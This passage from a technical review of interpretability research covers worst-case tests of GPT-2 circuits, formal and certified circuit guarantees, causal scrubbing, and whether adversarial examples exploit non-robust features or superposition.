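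The three circuits perform simple tasks:

- **Indirect object identification** is the task with John and Mary.
- **Docstring** uses a small transformer with four layers of attention heads. The model reads a Python function and the start of its documentation, which describes the function's parameters one by one, and has to name the next parameter.
- **Greater-than** uses GPT-2 Small. The model reads a text such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" and has to continue with two digits higher than 94.

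Each test needs a clean input and a corrupted one, which follows a similar template but lacks the information the task requires. For the first task, the corrupted sentence has three different names, so none stands out as the recipient. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran the model on the clean input and applied resample ablation to every connection outside the circuit, using signals from the corrupted input. This is stricter than keeping all the outgoing connections of each component in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that the looser test can make a circuit look better than it is, because the components can use connections that the circuit doesn't include.

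They drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs for each task and tested every combination, a million pairs in all.

| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If a model is certain of one word, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability the circuit gives that word. A divergence of 5.15 then means a probability of 0.6%, and 14.64 means about one in 2.3 million.

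### What the worst inputs had in common

In the worst pair for the first task, Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model's most likely next word was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them". The circuit's most likely word was also "them" in seven of the next nine pairs. The corrupted sentences probably explain this. In one, Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone, so "them" is a natural next word.

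Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but respond to romantic gifts. The ten pairs are weak evidence for this, because they contain only six different clean sentences, and four of the pairs share one sentence about a kiss. Grouping all million pairs by gift gives better evidence. Kisses and necklaces had some of the highest divergences, though the circuit also did badly on some other gifts in certain places. The data included only eight gifts, so the circuit may do even worse on others.

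In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted input, a function with the parameters "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit's most likely answer was "file", which was not a parameter of the clean function. Something outside the circuit must have carried that name to the output.

The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst pairs, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. The clean year was very high in all ten, usually 1694, which leaves only five correct answers, while the corrupted year ended in 01, which leaves 98. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso think the corrupted input spreads the circuit's probability over more numbers. This explains which pairs did worst, but perhaps not how badly they did. If the model divided its probability equally among the five numbers and the circuit among the 98, the divergence would be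 $\ln(98/5)$, about 3.0, which is well below the observed maximum.

### How many samples are enough?

A random sample can miss the worst inputs, so its maximum may be too low. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many independent samples are needed to bound a high percentile instead. To bound the $p$-th percentile with a safety margin $\epsilon$, they sort the divergences of $n$ samples from lowest to highest and take the value at position $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n\rceil$. The probability that this value is at least as high as the true percentile is

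$$F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n\rceil-1;\ n,\ p\big)$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}(x;n,p)$ is the chance of at most $x$ successes in $n$ attempts that each succeed with probability $p$.

Bounding the 95th percentile with 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01 requires 1,282 samples. The bound is the 1,231st smallest value. About 1,218 samples should fall below the true 95th percentile, and the bound is too low only if at least 1,231 do, which happens about 5% of the time. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 requires 31,236 samples.

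The million pairs are not independent, because they reuse the same 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest counting them as 1,000 samples, which gives 92% confidence for the 95th percentile with the same margin. Even a perfect bound on that percentile does not limit the divergence on the other 5% of inputs.

### Is the circuit or the ablation at fault?

Earlier studies of these circuits paired clean and corrupted inputs more carefully. In the first task, for example, the corrupted sentence kept the same place and gift and changed only the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired inputs freely, so the substituted signals also carried the wrong place and gift. They defend this by pointing out that Wang and colleagues' explanation doesn't mention places or gifts. If the explanation is complete, changing that information outside the circuit should make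 no difference.

When they repeated the test with matched pairs, the means fell to 0.59 for indirect object identification, 1.38 for docstring and 0.08 for greater-than, so most of the average divergence in the first test came from the free mixing. But the maximum was still 8.83 for indirect object identification, 15 times the mean, and 9.97 for docstring. For greater-than it was only 0.60. They list ten matched pairs for indirect object identification, each with a different clean sentence. In all ten, the model chose the right name and the circuit preferred the giver's name. This is much stronger evidence that the circuit is missing a part than an answer of "them", because the circuit's components are supposed to prevent this mistake.

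How well a circuit matches the model still depends on the choice of ablation. When Zhang and colleagues used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, the same circuit reproduced 40.6% of the model's mistakes, up from 15.2%, but its agreement with the model on correct answers fell from 99.5% to 91.2%. A match on one input is also weak evidence about the circuit as a whole. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a poor circuit can match the model on a single input by coincidence, and that adding correct connections can temporarily make the match on that input worse.

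A more direct test is to find the circuit's missing parts and add them. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads that would help Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduce the model's mistakes, and added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. On 26,000 new sentences, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the mistakes, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the mistakes. Biasing the circuit towards the giver's name reproduced 20.4%, so the added heads do more than make mistakes more common.

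Some of these heads carry information about the gift. The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the original circuit had missed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads had read at the gift with what they would have read at "snack", the circuit chose the right name in 107 of the 137 sentences. The gift therefore influences which name the model chooses, as the earlier results suggested, but the experiment doesn't show whether romance is part of the reason.

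Part of the gap in agreement between correct and incorrect answers arises because models tend to make mistakes when two answers have nearly equal logits, and any ablation can easily change which logit is higher. For a circuit in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that answers science questions, agreement was 80.0% on the questions the model got right and 54.9% on those it got wrong. It was only 46.7% on correctly answered questions whose logits were as close as those on the wrong ones. For every circuit tested on indirect object identification, however, a gap remained after accounting for how close the logits were.

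### Proving agreement over a whole region

Sampling can't rule out a bad input that nobody has tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore look for circuits that provably match the model on every input in a region. If $f_G$ is the full network and $f_C$ the circuit, the circuit is input-robust when

$$\big\|f_C(z\mid\overline{C}=\alpha)-f_G(z)\big\|\le\delta\qquad\text{for every } z\in\mathcal{Z}$$

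Here $\overline{C}$ is everything outside the circuit, held at fixed values $\alpha$, and $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed. The region $\mathcal{Z}$ contains every image within a small distance of one of the chosen images.

To check this condition, they copy the circuit and attach the copy to the full network so that both receive the same image. They then treat the two as a single network and use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. Analysing them separately would give much looser bounds. If the verifier showed only that a logit lies between 2 and 4 in both the network and the circuit, it could guarantee only that the two differ by at most 2, even if they are always equal.

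Like earlier automated searches, the one by Hadad and colleagues discards each component that the circuit can lose while still matching the network closely enough. They compared a version that checks the match on sampled inputs with one that requires a proof, using small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions. The components were single neurons for handwritten digits and image filters for the other datasets. The first column of results in the table gives the share of circuits found by the sampling version that matched the network closely enough throughout the region.

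| Images | Sampled circuits that met the condition | Components, sampled | Components, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Airport taxiways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

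All the proved circuits met the condition because the search rejected any removal that would have broken it. The more useful findings are how often the sampled circuits failed and how few extra components were enough to prevent those failures. The sampling search took less than a second.

Hadad and colleagues define a second guarantee that bears on the dispute about ablation. A circuit is patching-robust if it matches the model on the chosen images when the components outside it take any values the network could produce on images in the region. No choice of corrupted image from the region can then make the circuit fail. Of the circuits they found by setting outside components to zero or to their averages, 33% to 63% passed, depending on the dataset.

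They also prove when a circuit contains no superfluous components. Removing components one at a time can leave superfluous ones behind, because two components may cancel each other out. Suppose a network's output is $x_2$, and a circuit computes it as $x_2\oplus x_1\oplus x_1$, where $\oplus$ means "one or the other but not both". Removing either $x_1$ breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves $x_2$, which is correct. Under certain conditions, a circuit that has both guarantees can't contain components that are removable together but not individually, because adding components to it never breaks the match.

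These proofs cover tiny changes to the pixels of particular images. The failures in GPT-2 involve larger changes, such as from a sentence about a snack to one about a kiss, so the method would need a different kind of region to cover them. It also depends on verifiers that can't yet handle the largest models, and certified bounds for SAEs were already loose at single layers of language models.

### A guarantee about the choice of examples

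*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different guarantee, about the examples that researchers use to find a circuit. If someone adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ of these examples, every component that the method has certified remains in the circuit.

The method runs an ordinary circuit search 1,000 times, each time on a random subset of the examples. It keeps a component that appears in nearly all the resulting circuits and leaves out the rest. If $\tau$ is the share of runs that must agree and each example has a probability $p_{\text{del}}$ of being left out, then

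$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

With the usual settings for images, $\tau=0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}}=0.6$, the formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to one example. With larger collections of examples, $r$ can be larger, up to 59 in the experiments.

The resulting circuits are smaller than those from the ordinary search. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit needed 12.9% of the model's connections to reach full accuracy, while the ordinary circuit needed 30.0%. In an image classifier's "digital watch" circuit, the method dropped neurons that responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in pictures of watches.

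However, Anani and colleagues measured the circuits' accuracy, not their agreement with the model. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the full classifier was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. They tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would have scored 100%. A circuit that is right where its model is wrong may detect crocodiles well, but it doesn't explain what the model does with those photographs.

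### Using an explanation to prove a model's accuracy

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents proofs that cover every possible input, though for a very simple task. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, which attends to a number about 3.4 times as much as to a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to. The largest number therefore usually has the most influence on the output.

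Running such a model on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million, proves how accurate it is. The explanation allows shorter proofs. For example, the order of the numbers hardly matters, and if the model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on others. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes that the missing part takes the most harmful value possible, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

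| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Using part of the explanation | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Using most of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy or both. In models whose attention followed the simple description more closely, proofs of the same length did guarantee higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore recommends the method for grading a mechanistic explanation on both accuracy and simplicity, however someone found the explanation.

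The guarantee covers how often the model is right, not whether it matches a circuit on each input. It also weakens quickly when small errors combine. Suppose two parts of a model each deviate from the explanation by up to 1, but the deviations always cancel. A proof that doesn't include the reason they cancel has to allow for a total error of 2. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, and the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They think the same problem may affect larger models, where there may be no short explanation of why errors don't build up.

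### Checking each step on typical inputs

Statistical tests are much cheaper than proofs, and they can check whether an explanation is right about the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat an explanation as a short program that runs alongside the model. One function translates the model's activations into the program's terms, and another translates them back. They require four things to hold with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ on inputs from a given distribution:

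1. After any number of steps, the program's state matches the translated state of the model.
2. Each step of the program, when it starts from the model's real state, gives the same result as the model.
3. Replacing the model's first steps with the program's leaves the final answer unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step leaves the final answer unchanged.

The first and third conditions catch small errors that accumulate over several steps, which the other two can miss.

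They tested this on a transformer that decides whether a logical formula with five variables can be true. According to their explanation, the first part of the model divides the formula into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second part try out different values for the variables. The explanation of the first part was right on every test formula. For the neurons, they compared a simple description, in which each neuron responds to certain sets of values, with a more complex one. With 95% confidence, the simple description gave the wrong intermediate state at most 30.9% of the time, and the complex one at most 18.2%. But when they used the descriptions to predict the model's final answer, the error bounds were 0.3% for the simple one and 1.3% for the complex one. Testing only the final answers would therefore have favored the simple description, even though it was less accurate about what the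 neurons do.

These bounds hold for formulas drawn from the same distribution as the test data. An explanation could meet all four conditions with a very small $\epsilon$ and still be wrong on every formula of some rare kind.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), an older and widely known test, measures only average performance, but it is demanding in another way because it replaces every activation that the explanation implies is safe to replace, all at once. Suppose that, according to the explanation, one component checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. On an input that starts with 5, the test may use that component's activation from an input that starts with 8, because both numbers pass the check. For a component treated as unimportant in the explanation, it uses the activation from any input. The test repeats this at every step back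 to the input. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

Redwood Research tried this on a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced. On a scale where 100% is the model's normal performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels, an explanation that described some of the attention heads in detail preserved 88%, and one that described all the important heads in detail preserved 72%. A more specific explanation permits more replacements, so it has more ways to fail. For induction heads, the standard explanation preserved only 35%. After the researchers revised it to let the heads compare three tokens instead of one, and made some other changes, it preserved 86%.

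An explanation can score highly and still be wrong, though a low score does show that it is incomplete. The test can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data, as with the neuron that might detect either doctors or men. It can also miss components that suppress a useful heuristic. In the sentences about John and Mary, for example, some heads in GPT-2 Small lower the logit of the right name. An explanation that omits these heads may appear to account for all of the model's performance, because including them would only have reduced it.

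To solve this, Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add detail to the explanation in whatever way changes the score most. If a true detail changes the score a lot, the original explanation left out something important. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, has since written that the method's main contribution was negative results, which led the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later. He thinks few others adopted the test partly because it makes their explanations look bad, though someone noted in reply that an explanation of how a small model does modular addition held up quite well.

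## Do adversarial perturbations exploit real features or side effects of superposition?

Testing an explanation on worst-case inputs can show that it fails, but not why tiny changes to an input affect a network so much. The changes may alter patterns that people can't see but that help to predict the label. An explanation that mentions only visible patterns would then leave out part of what makes the network accurate. Alternatively, the changes may exploit a quirk of one network, which an explanation of its normal behaviour could safely ignore. They may also exploit superposition, by slightly activating many unrelated features that overlap with the one the attacker wants to change. Every feature could then have a sensible description, but nobody could predict the failure from the descriptions without also knowing how the features overlap.

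### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue for invisible but predictive patterns. By "feature" they mean any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. If the label $y$ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is useful when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some }\rho>0$$

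and robustly useful when it still predicts the label after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

Suppose that 1,000 pixels are on average 0.01 brighter than normal in pictures of cats and 0.01 darker in pictures of dogs, and that each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single pixel reveals little, but the average of all 1,000 has a standard deviation of only about 0.003, so whether it is above or below normal identifies the animal about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who darkens every pixel by 0.02 turns the average for a cat into the average for a dog. The average is therefore a useful feature but not a robust one, and training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use the feature.

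Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features. They altered each training image very slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then changed the label to match. A picture of a dog might be labeled "cat", for example. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The table gives its accuracy.

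| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. With random labels, a little of the accuracy may come from faint traces of visible features in the perturbations, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Such traces can't explain the accuracy in the last row. If every dog in the training data is labeled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will label ordinary dogs "cat" too, so a network that gets 43.7% right must have learned from the perturbations.

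Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from them were also the easiest to fool with attacks computed on the original network. This suggests that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns.

A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gave weaker results. They remade the training images to contain mainly the features used by a robust network, and ordinary training on these images produced some robustness. In a later replication, a network trained this way was only 2.0% accurate under a fairly strong attack, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on attacked inputs (adversarial training).

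Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. They also warn that methods that make explanations look more natural may do so by hiding patterns the network uses.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that some adversarial examples don't use patterns that help classify ordinary photographs. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way, and labelled each perturbed image with the class the fooled network assigned to it. A new network trained on these images and labels did not learn to classify ordinary photographs.

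Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced both results in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found another difference. They applied small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to images that fooled a network. After these changes, 95.1% of images from a standard attack still received the attacker's label, compared with 3.9% of images whose perturbations fooled only one network. Of the images in this second group, 85.7% went back to their correct label.

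To measure how common these quirks are in standard attacks, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. They called a perturbation a bug if it hardly changed the copies' average output, and concluded that it used features of the data if it changed that output about as much as swapping in a picture from the other class would. Very weak attacks were often bugs, while stronger ones mostly used features. Adversarial training protected networks well against bugs but stopped working once the attacker could make large enough changes to alter predictive features.

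Crawford and colleagues think that most cases lie between the two extremes. Their measure also relies on all the copies learning the same features, so it would count a real pattern as a bug if only the attacked network had learned it.

### Five features in two dimensions

The superposition account concerns how a network stores its features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it:

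$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. Before the network adds $b$ and applies ReLU, its readout of feature $i$ is

$$\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j$$

If the directions are perpendicular, every product $w_i\cdot w_j$ with $j\ne i$ is zero, and the readout depends only on $x_i$. With five features and two dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular. When the features are rarely active together, the network arranges their directions as a regular pentagon.

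Take five unit vectors, each 72 degrees from the next. The first has a product of $\cos 72°\approx0.309$ with each of its two neighbours and $\cos 144°\approx-0.809$ with each of the other two. An attacker who leaves the first input alone, raises both neighbours by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the other two by $\varepsilon$ moves the first readout by

$$2(0.309)\,\varepsilon+2(0.809)\,\varepsilon=\sqrt5\,\varepsilon\approx2.24\,\varepsilon$$

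With five perpendicular directions, which would need five dimensions, the same changes would not move it at all.

The effect grows with the number of features, because small changes add up as they do in the linear models of Goodfellow and colleagues. If a feature has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 1,000 others, increasing each of those others by $\varepsilon$ raises its readout by $100\varepsilon$.

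The interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once and a negative $b$ can cancel what remains. In the pentagon, one neighbour with a value of 1 adds 0.309 to the first readout, and a $b$ of −0.31 cancels this. If both neighbours have a value of 1, the readout is 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31, even though the first feature is absent. An attacker can choose this combination, which is rare in ordinary data.

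Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition increased, their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension, which they estimated by summing the squared weights in $W$ and dividing by the number of dimensions. They were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

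### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack from the overlaps and compared it with what a search finds. In their toy task, the input contains some evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The network compresses the input with a matrix $W_e$ and then reads out class $c$ along a direction $w_c$. The most efficient way to raise class $k$ relative to class $j$ is a perturbation

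$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

The cosine similarity between this and the results of projected gradient descent averaged 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored 0.00.

The match is close, but the test is not demanding because the network is linear. The gradient of the difference between two logits is the predicted direction at every input, so a search that follows gradients could hardly find a very different one. In the largest network, a search that doesn't use gradients reached a similarity of only 0.55.

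Other experiments on the toy task are more informative:

- When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.
- Accuracy under attack was 87.2% for ten classes in five dimensions but only 11.1% for eight classes in two. The number of classes alone can't explain this.
- When Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction perpendicular to all the others during training, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs alone.
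- Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs were independent and 98% of the time when strong correlations made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way.

They then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that changes "truck" to "car" also shifts the logits of other classes, such as by lowering "horse" and raising "ship". They predicted these side effects from the overlaps between the class directions and measured how well the predictions correlated with the shifts that actual attacks caused, leaving out the original and target classes. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

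| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predict the side effects well when the layer is narrow. This is partly expected, because an attack that has to raise "car" and lower "truck" in a two-dimensional space has few directions to choose from. The same trend appeared in two other kinds of network. It also appeared without a narrow layer when the researchers penalised large weights so heavily that the network used only a few dimensions.

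The last column is harder to explain if superposition is the main cause of these networks' vulnerability, because the wider networks should then have been much more robust. The average overlap between classes fell by four-fifths as the layer widened, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. Much of the vulnerability must come from somewhere else, such as fragile patterns in the photographs or overlapping features in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

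### Casper's objections

Stephen Casper had criticised the case for superposition before most of these experiments, in the 2023 series of posts on interpretability. One objection was that Elhage and colleagues had shown only a correlation. A network that represents more features may be easier to attack because the attacker has more features to use, whether or not those features interfere with each other.

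The toy experiments now resolve much of this. Keeping one class direction perpendicular changes the geometry but not the number of classes, and the attack changes as predicted. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also found that vulnerability generally rises with the number of features per dimension, but dips when the features form pairs that point in opposite directions. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

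Casper also objected that the measure of features per dimension depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling one layer's weights quadruples the measure without changing the predicted label. A commenter replied that the toy model's weights can't be rescaled this way, because the model uses the same matrix to compress and to reconstruct, so larger weights would spoil the reconstruction. The commenter agreed, however, that the measure doesn't carry over to other networks. Casper had overlooked the shared matrix and welcomed the correction.

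Casper thought the most important objection was about the shape of networks. If narrow layers have more superposition, and superposition causes vulnerability, deep and narrow networks should be easier to attack than shallow and wide ones of similar size and accuracy. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2022. Another commenter questioned the first assumption, since two networks with the same features and the same total number of neurons might have similar amounts of superposition. Casper answered that a narrow layer must carry more information per neuron than a wide one if both carry the same total. Neither had measured superposition in these networks, so the objection remains unresolved.

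Casper concluded that adversarial examples mostly exploit real features. The relabelled-data experiment is hard to explain otherwise, and perturbations like Nakkiran's don't usually appear unless someone specifically searches for them.

### Can both accounts be right?

Interference alone doesn't explain how a new network could learn anything from relabelled images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues' toy models offer one way this could work. When two features often occur together and the network has no room to give them perpendicular directions, it gives them similar ones. An attacker who raises one feature then also raises its neighbours, which tend to accompany it in the data. A new network could therefore learn a real pattern from these perturbations, even though the attack exploited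 the overlap between directions.

On this view, non-robust features and superposition can describe the same perturbation, one in terms of the data and the other in terms of how the network stores it. A similar question remains open about the images in which elephants helped make CLIP mistake cats for dogs, since concepts may share neurons because they are correlated.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) links the two accounts more directly. Elimadi trained toy models to store 100 features, 30 strong and 70 faint, in 20 dimensions. After adversarial training, the models dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four sparsity levels tested. After ordinary training, they dropped none at two of those levels. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features, leaving fewer to pack into the same space.

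The result depends heavily on how Elimadi defined "non-robust". The faint features never exceeded 0.2, while the attacker could change the input by a total of roughly 1, enough to erase or imitate any of them. Non-robust features in photographs can be highly predictive, and a network loses accuracy when it drops them.

### Does robust training always reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis found less superposition after adversarial training in toy models, and indirect evidence of the same in ResNet18, an image classifier. At a fixed number of active features, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, which would be expected if those versions had fewer overlapping features. Attacked images also activated more features than ordinary ones, averaging 351 against 126 in the last group of layers. This fits the interference account, but an attack that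 adds real patterns from another class could also activate more features.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different conclusion by counting features. They train a sparse autoencoder and calculate each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation. The effective number of features is

$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Four features with equal shares give $F=4$. If one has a share of 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

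By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased superposition. The number of features as much as doubled on tasks with two classes, but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Small networks tended to lose features, and large networks tended to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the deepest layers rose up to fourfold.

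Bereska and colleagues think that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without spare capacity has to discard some. Their feature counts depend on how well the autoencoder works, and they recommend using the counts only for comparisons. Gorton and Lewis measured reconstruction error instead, on networks trained on different photographs, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. But if robustness can increase along with superposition, reducing superposition can't be the only way to make a network robust.

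### Are robust networks easier to interpret?

Earlier research found that adversarially trained image classifiers have clearer gradients and more recognisable features. Ilyas and colleagues would expect this, because training against small input changes discourages a network from using patterns that people can't see. However, a network with clear features can still have complicated circuits.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this by continuing GPT-2 Small's training on a billion tokens in two ways, once normally and once with attacks on the vectors that represent the input tokens. Both versions preferred the right name in more than 99% of sentences like the one where John gives Mary a drink. An attack raised the loss by 1.64 in the normal version and by only 0.36 in the version trained with attacks.

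The robust version's features were simpler by two measures. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed its activations with 2.65% less error, and 1,196 features were active at the relevant words, compared with 1,612 in the normal version. Elimadi then ranked the model's 32,491 connections by estimated importance, kept the top ones and applied resample ablation to the rest, using sentences with the names swapped. The table shows how many connections were enough to recover a given share of the average gap between the two names' logits.

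| Share of the gap recovered | Normal version | Robust version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The normal version is slightly better for a rough sketch of the mechanism, but a nearly complete account is much smaller for the robust version. Elimadi tested only circuit sizes that roughly doubled at each step, so the true ratio at 95% could be anywhere from four to 16. The robust version's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the three other robust versions that passed Elimadi's checks, and in a pair of models trained on different text.

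These percentages are averages over sentences, so a useful next test is whether the robust version's circuit also reproduces the model's mistakes. The comparison also covers only one small model, and only one task on which both versions did equally well. On the greater-than task, the robust version again needed fewer connections at 95%, but it was also worse at the task, which may be why its circuit was smaller.

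The experiment didn't require anyone to explain either circuit in words, and it doesn't show whether the connections in the robust version are easier to describe. Two thousand connections are far fewer than 16,000, but still many more than a person can easily follow.
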